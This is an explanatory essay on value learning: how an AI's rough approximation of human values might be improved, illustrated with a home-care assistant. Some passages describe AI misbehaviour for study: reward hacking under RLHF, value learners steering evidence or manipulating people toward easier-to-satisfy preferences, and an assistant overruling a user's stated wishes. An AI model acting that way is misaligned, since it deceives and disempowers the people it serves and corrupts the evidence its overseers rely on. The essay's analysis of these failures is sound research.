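# Using approximate knowledge of human values to find better approximations

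## What it means to approximate someone's values, and how a rough guess can improve itself

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from evidence, such as their choices, answers and complaints, instead of working from a finished list. At any moment, the system has only an approximation, which is an incomplete or partly wrong account of someone's values that can still rank some outcomes correctly. The target is the person or group whose values the system is trying to approximate, along with the version of those values that counts. That version might be what they want today, what they would want with better information, or some idealised form of it. Bootstrapping means using the current approximation to find or recognise a better one. If bootstrapping works, the first approximation only has to be good enough to help the system find a better one.

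Suppose an AI assistant arranges help at home for an older woman who cares about safety, independence and company. She set it up shortly after a fall and has told it only about safety. Many of its conclusions are still right, such as that a rail beside the bath is better than no rail, and that a carer who turns up is better than one who does not. But on safety alone, it would wrongly choose a live-in carer who takes over the cooking, which she would hate, over an alarm pendant and one visit a day. It would also rate two equally careful carers the same, even if only one likes to talk, which matters to her.

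Some gaps may be in her values themselves. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers usually collect preference data through forced choices, which don't let people answer that two options are incomparable and can make a fully rational person look less than rational. If she really cannot rank an afternoon of company against an afternoon of doing as she pleases, ranking them makes an account of her values less accurate.

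### Why the full account is not available at the start

Nobody knows how to write a complete specification of human values, which would make approximation unnecessary. Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* argues that hard thinking alone is unlikely to produce a good one, because even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) takes a more basic reason from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which is that philosophers do not agree on how to paraphrase happiness in other abstract words, let alone in terms that a program could compute.

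Researchers have not settled what they mean by human values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment, drawn from 576 that cite four standard works, and found that most never define values and use preferences as a substitute. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, found that researchers use the terms "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and concluded that people have trouble expressing what they value in any of these forms.

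A list of someone's values would also go out of date. American law once gave landowners everything above their land, to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1946, since otherwise every transcontinental flight would have exposed its operator to countless trespass suits. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, uses the case to show that nobody could have worked out how to extend the old preference from a record of it alone; they needed the reasons behind it. Much smaller changes in circumstances matter too. For example, *value learning in the absence of ground truth* observes that leaving a party early is usually fine, but probably not when it is your sister's bachelorette party.

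In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) separates three problems: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want and what actions will lead to, and keeping up with a target that changes, partly under the influence of AI systems. Großmann concludes that alignment is not well defined. Value learning can still work despite much of this. Even if the target is neither unique nor permanent, an assistant may have excellent evidence that a particular woman does not want a stranger running her kitchen.

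How much would a designer have to convey? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, treat this as a question about bits. Let $r^*$ be the function that scores outcomes as the designer really would, and $\hat r$ the one that the agent maximises. If the designer sends a message of $k$ bits and the agent builds $\hat r$ from it, then

$$k \ge I(r^*; \hat r),$$

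where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much $\hat r$ reveals about $r^*$. Under their conditions, making $\hat r$ safe for a very capable agent to maximise would take an impractically large number of bits. The conditions matter. The objective scores outcomes only, it stays fixed, and the agent is extremely competent; with the right limit on the agent's capabilities, the same imperfect objective yields valuable outcomes. So the theorem tells against writing down an approximation and turning a powerful system loose on it. It does not cover an approximation that people keep correcting.

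### Value-laden questions

More knowledge of the world does not by itself show what people value. Suppose someone asks an AI system to cure a patient's cancer without important side effects. One candidate drug raises the patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by five per cent, which hardly anyone would mind. Another raises serotonin by five per cent and changes the patient's mood, which most people would mind a great deal. A perfect model of human biology would predict both changes but would not indicate whether either was important.

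The phrase "important side effect" is value-laden because nobody can tell what counts as one without knowing what people care about. "Safe enough" is also value-laden when the assistant has to decide whether the woman may keep using her gas stove. Awkwardly, most of the words we would use to describe improving an account of her values are value-laden too, such as "relevant detail", "mistake" and "better".

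### When a rough guess becomes a goal

A proxy is a measurable goal that somebody uses in place of the values it stands for. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists test scores for education, step counts for health, and citation counts for good research. The assistant's knowledge that the woman wants to be safe is an approximation. It becomes a proxy when the assistant turns it into a number, such as falls per month, and starts arranging her life to lower that number. It is then subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it strongly.

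Neth works through a small example in a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The two quantities in the original are happiness and beauty, but the example also applies to a person who values safety, $x$, and company, $y$. True value is $x + y$. Resources are limited, so $2^x + 2^y$ cannot exceed 20, and neither quantity can be negative. The best feasible arrangement gives the person about 3.32 of each, or 6.64 in total. An assistant that maximises $x$ alone gives them about 4.25 of safety and no company. This lowers their total from 6 to 4.25 if they began with 3 of each, but raises it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if they began with 2 of each.

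More generally, maximising such a proxy eventually drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible value. Whether this leaves people worse off depends on where they started. According to Neth, it does if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. This is a modest assumption about someone who has friends, and it explains how a guess can be useful at first and harmful later.

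Developers of current language models rely on proxies for human values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's responses and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes this as giving the system a partial encoding of human values. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but further optimisation can lead to unfamiliar outputs whose scores depend on superficial features. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) separates a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which more optimisation stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form occurs depends on the errors in the proxy. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large amounts of real merit, the top scores are mostly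 due to error.

### The apparent circle

The obvious remedy is to replace the account with a better one before that happens, but the system then needs a standard for judging which account is better. If that standard is the person's own values, the system must already know the values it is trying to find.

Petersen gives a sharper version of the argument. The chess program AlphaZero could learn to value its queen because having the queen tended to help it win. It had no similar standard for judging winning itself. Adjusting a goal in response to feedback requires measuring it against some standard, and that standard must already have been the real goal. On this argument, a system can learn how to achieve its final values but can never learn the final values themselves.

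Bostrom's way around this, which Petersen retells, is to give an AI system the fixed goal of realising whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. The system's beliefs about the description can change as it learns more about the person who wrote it. Even before it has learned much, it has a reason not to hurt people, since the description probably rules that out. The assistant is in this position if its goal is to help the woman live as she wants to, and "she wants to be safe" is only its first belief about what that involves. However, somebody still has to specify what counts as the envelope, so much of the difficulty shifts to that specification.

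Petersen argues that a vague goal can become more definite through a search for coherence, in which any belief or value can be revised. He compares this to seating guests at a wedding, where one moves people around until the whole arrangement works as well as possible. The woman asks for safety, turns down the live-in carer and keeps the neighbour talking at the door. These facts fit together if she also values company and her own kitchen, but if we assume she values only safety, we have to treat most of her behaviour as error.

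The method has a characteristic failure that Petersen calls "thinkful wishing", which means adjusting what one wants to match what one can get. Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that one standard design for a value learner has an incentive to steer its evidence towards values that are easier to satisfy. An assistant makes this mistake if it finds company hard to arrange and then concludes that the person it helps never wanted much of it. A warning sign is a series of revisions that all make the assistant's job easier.

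Recognising some improvements takes much less than complete knowledge of someone's values. Neth describes a procedure that requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, not by how much. The procedure is to pursue the best available proxy, stop when things start to get worse, look for a better proxy, and repeat. The woman cannot write out her values, but she can usually tell that this week was worse than last. The procedure does not guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement on the starting point, because things may get worse immediately. It also requires a system that lets people switch it off, and it does nothing about harm that she fails to notice.

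A rough account of a person's values can also include her wish to have it improved. Someone who asks for help after a fall, for example, does not mean that one request to govern the rest of her life. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, Wei Dai proposed building on this kind of knowledge. A system would first learn only how people want their lives to go while they work out the rest of their values. They might want a safe and supportive setting, with time to think and talk. The system would then learn their full values from lives that went that way.

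Shah replied that the proposal treats people as fallible about everything except how they want their lives to go. People may ask for freedom from manipulation, he said, when they would be better off letting the AI system argue with them. Dai conceded the point, and Shah granted that the result might still be close enough for a great future. In effect, they disagreed about how accurately a system must know the part of someone's values it starts from. The method would be circular if judging any correction required knowing all of someone's values. It requires only that the part relevant to that correction be roughly right, though a system can fail to meet even this weaker requirement without detecting the failure.

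### Two readings of "better"

Stuart Armstrong's essay *Learning values, or defining them?* starts with two questions. The first is whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which the referee allowed a goal that Maradona had scored with his hand. Nobody has searched thoroughly for the teapot, but either it is there or it isn't. Everyone already has the relevant facts about the match, but answering the question requires deciding whether "won" means the official result or a victory within the rules.

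On the factual reading, a better account of someone's values comes closer to a fixed fact about what they value, while on the interpretive reading, it is one they find more acceptable as an interpretation of them. Armstrong thinks that many proposals claim to discover a true set of values when they are offering a definition. Researchers who see odd results then try to make the procedure converge better, when they should ask whether it defines human values well. In the essay *Goodhart*, Charlie Steiner also rejects a single set of true values as a foundation for value learning. Shah defends the factual way of talking by arguing that if all possible courses of action have an order from worst to best, some function captures it. A commenter answered that producing the order would require difficult judgement calls, by a standard nobody can properly describe.

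The two readings agree about a bath rail but differ when the woman insists that she is fine on her own and also rings the pharmacy three times a week to chat. An assistant on the factual reading may decide that she is lonely whatever she says, and overrule her based on a fact it cannot show her. An assistant on the interpretive reading would describe the pattern to her and ask whether she recognises herself in it, but a persuasive assistant could talk her into an account that suits the assistant. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, another of Armstrong's essays, offers a test that is useful on both readings. An adequate account of her values must not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by her current values, and it must give heavy weight to anything she values strongly unless her other values strongly oppose it.

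### The steps in order

Approximating human values starts with deciding whose values to target, and which version of them, then making a first approximation from the available evidence. The next steps are to decide which details the approximation can leave out and to use what it already contains to choose the next question. People also have values about how others should learn and interpret their values, and these should guide the work. A more capable system may later take over the search. Someone then has to judge whether the approximations are really improving, and to know which errors the approximations cannot correct by themselves.

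## Deciding whose values to approximate

The accuracy of an account of values depends on whose values it is meant to describe. The woman in the example has a daughter who pays for part of her care and worries about another fall. Suppose the assistant is weighing two accounts of what matters in that house, one that puts safety first and one that puts independence first. The first is closer to the daughter's values, and the second is closer to her mother's. More evidence about the two women would give the assistant a better idea of what each of them values, but it would not show whose values the assistant should try to approximate.

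It also matters which version of a person's values an assistant approximates. Suppose a woman refuses an alarm pendant because she wrongly believes the neighbours would hear her if she fell. An assistant that approximates what she wants today leaves the pendant out of its plans, while one that approximates what she would want with better information has to treat her refusal as a mistake.

The rough account includes some of what people think about fairness and who deserves a say, but it cannot settle whose values to approximate, because its answer depends on whom it was learned from. If the assistant learned it from the daughter, it will probably favour consulting the family, whereas if it learned it from her mother, it will probably favour asking her mother. Choosing the widest possible group does not avoid the problem. Yudkowsky (2004) argues in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that programmers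 who hand decisions to humanity are still making a decision themselves.

A commenter on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, listed some rules that people might call fair. These included giving equal weight to everyone alive, to everyone who has ever lived, or to every creature whose wishes one could plausibly work out. Other options were weighting people by their present influence and counting future generations. The commenter then imagined becoming dictator of the world and trying to act decently. People would have justified objections both to dividing all resources equally and to leaving them where they are. There can therefore be good reasons for choosing a target, but those reasons will already depend on somebody's values.

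### One person, or one user within limits

The narrowest target is the values of one person at one time, which is Stuart Armstrong's choice. Nobody has to weigh one person's values against another's, all the evidence concerns one mind, and that person can object when the assistant gets their values wrong. Fixing the time also means the assistant cannot score better by changing what the person wants later.

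The drawback is that everyone else counts only as far as she cares about them. If she doesn't care whether her carer gets a lunch break, a perfect approximation of her values will give that break no weight. A person's values at one moment may also be too limited to protect that person. Yudkowsky gives the examples of infants and people with Alzheimer's disease, whose wishes, worked out in isolation, might not include being rescued in any sense the rest of us would recognise.

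Much alignment research aims at a somewhat wider target: systems that follow their operator's intentions but refuse harmful requests. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) grant that the motive is sound, since refusals are meant to avert the worst catastrophes, but they object that a request can be harmless by itself and damaging in a competition. For example, two rival parties might each ask a system to persuade people to vote for them. Each system does what its operator wants, and the campaigns become so persuasive that they erode everyone's ability to judge anything. A rule against obviously harmful requests would not prevent this. Somebody also has to write the limits, which brings back the question of whose values they should reflect.

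### Asking the public

One answer is to let a large group of people supply the values directly. In 2023, Ganguli and colleagues tried this with Collective Constitutional AI, an extension of training on written principles. Participants used an online platform called Polis to submit statements about how an AI system should behave and to vote on one another's statements. Polis favours statements that win support across different clusters of voters over those with the most votes in total. A language model then uses the resulting principles to compare possible responses, and these comparisons become training data.

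Klingefjord and colleagues argue that this method finds agreement on statements too vague to guide anything, such as "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". The woman and her daughter could both vote for the AI system to do the right thing and still disagree about the live-in carer. The critics were presenting a rival method and picked their own examples, some of which are more definite, such as a statement that the AI should not give advice. Still, a rule that rewards support from every side favors wording that each side can interpret in its own way.

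Their alternative, moral graph elicitation, starts from a narrower definition of a value. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open, which is merely instrumental, and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation, which expresses a value. The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and each chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son would not do his homework, and one from somebody asking which weapons the rioters of 6 January had used.

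A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed each participant about what the answer should take into account. When people offered slogans, it asked what they had paid attention to in their own choices, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It turned their replies into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which they could edit until it seemed right. About 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card, including some who had started with "Abortion is murder".

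To connect the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who had moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser, or answered "not sure". If a majority judged that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages that passes credit along a chain. If one person judges A wiser than B and another judges C wiser than A, then C gains from both judgements.

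Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. On the abortion question, a value called "Informed Autonomy", from a woman who had herself considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This suggests that a public process can find relevant experience without anyone naming the experts beforehand, although the evidence is only one value on one question.

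Participants were as likely to endorse values that came from a different question (38.3 per cent) as values that came from their own (38.2 per cent), which the researchers take as evidence that the values generalise. But the software chose which cards to offer partly for their similarity to the participant's own card, which may partly explain why the two rates were so close. A more serious worry is that GPT-4 both conducted the interviews and wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change of mind look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have introduced bias. They left training a system on the graph to later work, so the figures show how satisfied people were with the target, not how a system trained on it would behave.

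Research from 2025 and 2026 supports some of these design choices. The 2025 review noted that people have trouble expressing their values, which is a reason to interview them instead of giving them a questionnaire. The moral graph also avoids some forced choices by leaving a conflict open when no balancing value resolves it, which happened about 4 per cent of the time. But Großmann's 2026 point about shifting targets applies fairly strongly to a method in which a chatbot helps people say what they care about.

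### How pooling can erase an objection

Developers usually collect something much simpler than a moral graph. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a single scoring function to many people's choices between pairs of responses, without recording who made which choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input, such as a person's income, mood or reading of the instructions. They proved that fitting one score to such data amounts to applying a particular voting rule.

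The standard model assumes that the probability of someone preferring option $a$ to option $b$ depends on the two scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}.$$

Now let $p(a,b)$ be the share of actual comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$, with one half for a tie or for an option against itself. The Borda count of $a$ is its average share over the whole set of options $A$:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b).$$

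The theorem states that the fitted scores rank the options in the order of their Borda counts. This is because, at the best fit, the model's predicted total wins for each option match its total wins in the data, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an option with more wins must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can fit any set of scores. Real training only approximates these conditions.

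Suppose ten people use the same home assistant, and its developer wants one default way of checking that they are all right. Eight slightly prefer cameras in every room, but the other two would find cameras unbearable.

| Option | Value to each of the eight | Value to each of the two | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 6 | −20 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Pendant | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.57 |
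| Daily phone call | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.23 |

Cameras win 80 per cent of comparisons against each rival, so their Borda count is $(0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.70$, the highest of the three, but their average value is by far the lowest. Following the pooled score would mean recommending cameras for everyone, even if the two objectors rated them at −2,000, because a comparison records which option someone prefers, not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with hidden context, no algorithm can always recover the order of the average values, even from unlimited comparisons. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off students to stop mentioning a grant that poorer students need.

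Borda count can also go against the majority. If four of the ten people object to cameras instead of two, the pendant wins by 0.63 to 0.57, even though six people still prefer cameras to the pendant. Cameras win again if the phone call, which is nobody's favourite, is removed from the list. Whoever draws up the options therefore has some control over the result. The six also have some control, because they can make cameras win by falsely claiming to prefer the phone call to the pendant. This incentive to misreport is a well-known feature of Borda count, and it carries over to pooled preference data.

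Pooling does little harm when people's values differ from the average at random and in the same pattern for every option, because the fitted order then matches the order of average values. That condition fails when a group has a reason to object to one particular option. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving less weight to extreme values is sometimes safer, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

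Their partial remedy is to have the model estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version of the method, the visible features explained 89 per cent of the variation for the helpfulness data, 77 per cent for the harmlessness data and only 53 per cent for the mixture, so the hidden disagreement was detectable. An ordinary scoring model preferred the harmful response for 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, while the best model that judged responses by the bottom of their range did so for 13.4 per cent. The hidden difference here was between two sets of instructions, not two groups of people, but the same caution would count against the cameras, though it would show only that somebody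 objects, not who or why.

### What people would want if they knew more

Public processes and pooled comparisons both record what people think now. Yudkowsky proposed a target that allows for people's mistakes. In his starting example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, which Yudkowsky calls his volition. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to all of humanity. The target is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. An AI system would act on these extrapolated wishes only where they agree.

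Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's original account, a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent, so the two people who cannot bear cameras would have a better chance than under Borda count. He also wanted it to be easier for extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. According to Arbital, nearly everybody might agree that they don't want to be killed by a runaway machine but never agree on pizza toppings. Where people's wishes fail to converge, the system should leave the matter to them.

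Unlike narrower targets, CEV leaves room for moral growth. If the ancient Greeks had written their own values into a machine, it might have filled the future with glorious deaths in battle. Unlike those targets, CEV also gives people who disagree something to agree on. Two physicists with different estimates of the electron's mass would each refuse to let the other's number go into a machine, but they could both accept a machine that used sound methods to find the answer.

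Nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation, and the instructions for it, such as "know more", are themselves value-laden. Arbital's account recommends against CEV as the goal of anyone's first advanced system. Extrapolation also raises a problem of authority. Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping a friend should stop extrapolating at the point where the friend would no longer readily agree, and should accept "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" as final. He makes an exception for very powerful AI systems, because granting a fatal wish would not be kind. This exception leaves the woman with little defence if a system tells her that a wiser version of herself would have chosen the live-in carer.

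CEV applies bootstrapping to the choice of target. Yudkowsky called its first version an "initial dynamic", a temporary procedure good enough to determine what procedure people would want in its place. The replacement might be another way of extrapolating volition, or no AI system at all. In a mailing list message, Yudkowsky described switching on the system as acting on an approximation of humanity's collective volition, which might then choose to change its own workings.

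A procedure for improving an approximation of human values needs a definite starting point. It can start from what people would mean by "wisdom" if they knew more and thought faster, and then repeat the process using the answer. Starting from what they would mean by it if they were wiser would be circular. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He was content with this as long as the result was a good place to live, but people who would have fared better under another starting procedure might not be content with it.

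### Grounding the target in evolved psychology

Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, finds CEV too loosely defined to rely on. He proposes telling an AI system that "human values" means the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes humans prefer, and that evolutionary psychology is where to look for them. The system could then investigate a factual question instead of an unsolved problem in moral philosophy. It would also have a theory of how human preferences go wrong. For example, a taste for sugar helped people when sugar was scarce but harms them now that it is abundant.

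Evolved moral intuitions rank only some outcomes against each other, giving what Dearnaley calls an approximate partial ordering. They very clearly rule out AI systems killing everyone but give little guidance on how a society should balance individual freedom against cohesion, so many different goals for an AI system would be compatible with them. As for who counts, he argues that humans evolved to treat members of their own society roughly equally, and that a society which trades across the globe includes every human being and, to some extent, dogs and cats. AI systems would have no moral weight of their own, since they did not evolve and people can build them to want nothing for themselves, but a human mind copied into a computer would still count.

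Dearnaley admits that much of the field consists of plausible hypotheses that are hard to test, so his proposal names a target but does not yet describe it. A commenter raised the deeper objection that evolved morality favours one's own tribe. Concern for all of humanity developed late, and a system that studied evolved intuitions might learn to favour insiders. The commenter added that drives for dominance are as human as fairness. Dearnaley replied that he means only the part of human values that the great majority share. But if people's intuitions differ about who belongs to society, the shared part cannot settle the question, and somebody has to judge whether to extend concern from the tribe to the whole species, as Dearnaley does.

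The proposal also returns to idealisation. When an evolved value does harm in modern conditions and there is no easy fix, Dearnaley would have the AI system discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and thought faster, which is close to Yudkowsky's formula. Dearnaley also asks them to imagine being better adapted to their present surroundings. His version still gives the extrapolation a firmer starting point, and he would limit how far it goes.

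### Whether people outside the group can get in

If the first group chosen is too narrow, its members may notice and widen it. Arbital's account relies on this to defend starting with living humans and leaving out other mammals. If humans would, on reflection, want animals to have a say, then extrapolating human wishes will give animals a say. But if including animals from the start proved to be a mistake, it might be impossible to undo, because the animals' extrapolated wishes would also count and could block any correction.

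The same reasoning would justify a much smaller group. The people who built the system could extrapolate only their own wishes and trust themselves to include everyone else if that was right. Arbital's account concedes this and defends including everyone alive on political grounds. Living people can object or withdraw their support, while animals and the dead cannot. Infants and isolated tribes cannot object either, but they are included because they will live in the future that the system shapes, because ignoring them seems worse than ignoring the dead, and because "everyone alive" is a simple line to draw. These are sensible reasons for a compromise, but they do not show that "everyone alive" is the right group.

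Yudkowsky prefers starting points that leave more options for changing course later. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* lists alternatives to a single procedure for all of humanity, including a separate procedure for each person and a procedure based on one person. Yudkowsky argues against separate procedures on the grounds that humanity acting together could later decide to let each person go their own way. Isolated individuals, he argues, could not rewrite the rules that govern how they interact, so any error in those rules would be permanent.

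A procedure that starts with everyone's values could still end up excluding some people. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity were selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refused to write a list of inalienable rights into the procedure because he thought he would get at least three out of ten wrong, and suggested at most a "last judge" who could switch the system off. Arbital's account adds a vote, based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, that could reject the result. If it did, the fallback would leave out those parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would lead them to ignore everyone else if they had the power. This gives minorities some protection, but only if the contributors object on their behalf.

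Including a wide range of people is also risky, as Thomas Cederborg pointed out. Under one proposal for combining people's wishes, they bargain, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person decides everything. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The rest would give up almost anything to avoid a 1 per cent chance of it, so a tiny, malicious group could take control of the whole future. In 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the rule. Designers therefore have to consider how the system will combine people's wishes when they decide whom to include.

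In all these proposals, people outside the group depend on those inside it caring about them. Better value learning helps the outsiders only when the insiders care and the system has not yet learned this. If the insiders don't care, a more accurate approximation will exclude the outsiders more reliably. For the home assistant, the outsiders are most likely to be the carers. If the woman likes them and would hate to see them exhausted, an assistant with a better approximation of her values will allow for their rest breaks. If she never thinks about them, their breaks will have to come from employment law, their agency, or a complaint that the assistant must act on regardless of her preferences.

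## Making the first approximation

Suppose everyone agrees that the assistant should approximate what the woman herself values today. The assistant could start by recording her choices for a few months and looking for the values that best explain them. Economists call values inferred this way revealed preferences. AI researchers have a similar method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes behaviour and searches for a reward function (a rule for scoring actions) that would explain it.

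People make mistakes, which makes it hard to infer what they want from what they do. The woman has refused a walking frame ever since her fall. She may dislike looking frail, or she may think she is steadier than she is. To infer from her refusal what she wants, the assistant has to know how good she is at getting what she wants, and it can't judge that without knowing what she wants.

### One refusal, many explanations

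Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how serious this problem is. They describe a person in two parts. A reward function $R$ scores every action in every situation, and a planner $p$ turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. If $\pi$ is the complete list of what the person does in each situation, a planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour when

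$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Their first theorem is that every reward function has some planner that makes it fit the person's behavior. The proof is very short, because one can always pick a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. The observer in the theorem already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would not help. The following accounts of the woman all fit her refusal, and everything else she does, equally well.

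| What she wants | How she pursues it | What would follow for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| To stay on her feet without looking frail | Sensibly, though she underestimates the risk of a fall | Find a less conspicuous aid |
| To fall over and look frail | So badly that she always does the opposite of what would help | Help her fall |
| Nothing at all | By fixed habit | Do anything, since no outcome matters to her |
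| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly | Never correct her |

The account in which she wants to fall comes from reversing both the planner and the reward function in the sensible account. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so a person who wants the opposite and fails at everything behaves exactly like the person in the sensible account. Suppose the assistant notices that she leans on a trolley at the supermarket. This is consistent with her accepting support when it doesn't make her look frail, but equally consistent with her wanting to fall and always failing.

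A wrong guess could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm as regret, the difference between the best result someone could have had and the result they got. They apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that behaviour alone cannot rule out gives it at least half of the largest regret possible.

Scientists often choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running any pair that fits the woman's behaviour gives $\pi$, and a few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into an account in which she has fixed habits or one in which she does everything perfectly. These absurd accounts therefore can't be much longer than the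 shortest account that fits. The account in which she wants to fall is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one.

A sensible account probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how large each of the person's biases is. In one experiment, people changed what they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of a real person would need many such details. The claim that the sensible account is longer is a conjecture, but the results about the absurd accounts are proved for any programming language in which the extra steps are short. Counting the program's running time as well as its length still doesn't favor the sensible account.

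### What a normative assumption adds

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, which specify what counts as a preference or a mistake. Behaviour alone cannot determine this.

Preference learning already uses a first approximation. The formula in the previous section for fitting scores to people's choices assumes that people pick the better option more often than the worse one. This assumption rules out the woman who fails at everything. But the formula also treats mistakes as random, so a mistake that someone makes every time looks like a preference. If the woman forgets to lock the back door every night, the formula implies that she prefers it unlocked.

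A more useful assumption might be that if an outcome dismays someone, they probably didn't want it. With this assumption, the assistant can learn from its observations again. Her dismay after a stumble is evidence that she doesn't want to fall, and the supermarket trolley is evidence that she objects to how the frame looks.

The initial assumption about what is rational can determine the answer. When a woman refuses a walking frame after a fall, her daughter might assume that nobody sensible would do so, which makes the refusal a mistake before the assistant has looked at any evidence. Even careful people differ on these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another study in which some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

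Looking at how someone reaches a decision could help too. In an example from the same paper, Alice has a strong poker hand, but her opponent Bob is playing very confidently. She stays in. She may want money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be relying on his confidence. If we could see which she was calculating, we could tell what she wanted. But we would need to know what the quantities in her head stood for, and working that out for a human brain is a hard problem in itself.

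### Choices and statements as evidence

Even with a reasonable normative assumption, each kind of evidence has its own typical errors. Choices are good evidence about trade-offs that people actually face, including ones they have never put into words. But choices depend on the options available. If the only frame available is a grey hospital model, the woman's refusal is weak evidence about her view of frames in general. Some choices also fail to achieve their goal, which doesn't show that the person wanted to fail.

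Choices can also mislead when a system steers people towards values that are easier to satisfy. It might show them manipulative advertisements and conclude from their purchases that they love the product. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system can have a reason to do this even if it thinks the purchases probably don't reflect what people want, because a small chance that the new preference is genuine can outweigh the likely harm. An assistant that nags the woman until she accepts the frame should not count her acceptance as evidence that she wanted it.

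A person's statements about her values can cover things that her choices rarely reveal, such as what she would want if she became confused, and she can correct them herself. But asking people about their values introduces errors. Changing the order of survey questions can change how people assess their own values, and people tend to overlook their own biases. The anchoring experiment with social security numbers also applies to statements, because it measured the prices people said they would pay.

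People who give the same answer may also have different reasons for it. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had three people judge each of 500 short moral cases and select the principles behind their judgements. The annotators agreed on about 88 per cent of the judgements, but for everyday wrongdoing the overlap between the principles they chose averaged only 0.42, where 1 means identical choices. Some of this difference is harmless, since an act can be both dishonest and hurtful. But an assistant that knows only that the woman refuses the frame shouldn't infer her reason from what other people say.

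### Why a text predictor might learn a concept of values

Much of what the assistant needs to know is common knowledge, such as the fact that many people find a walking frame embarrassing. Language models acquire a lot of this by learning to predict text. John Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives a reason to think they might also acquire a usable concept of human values.

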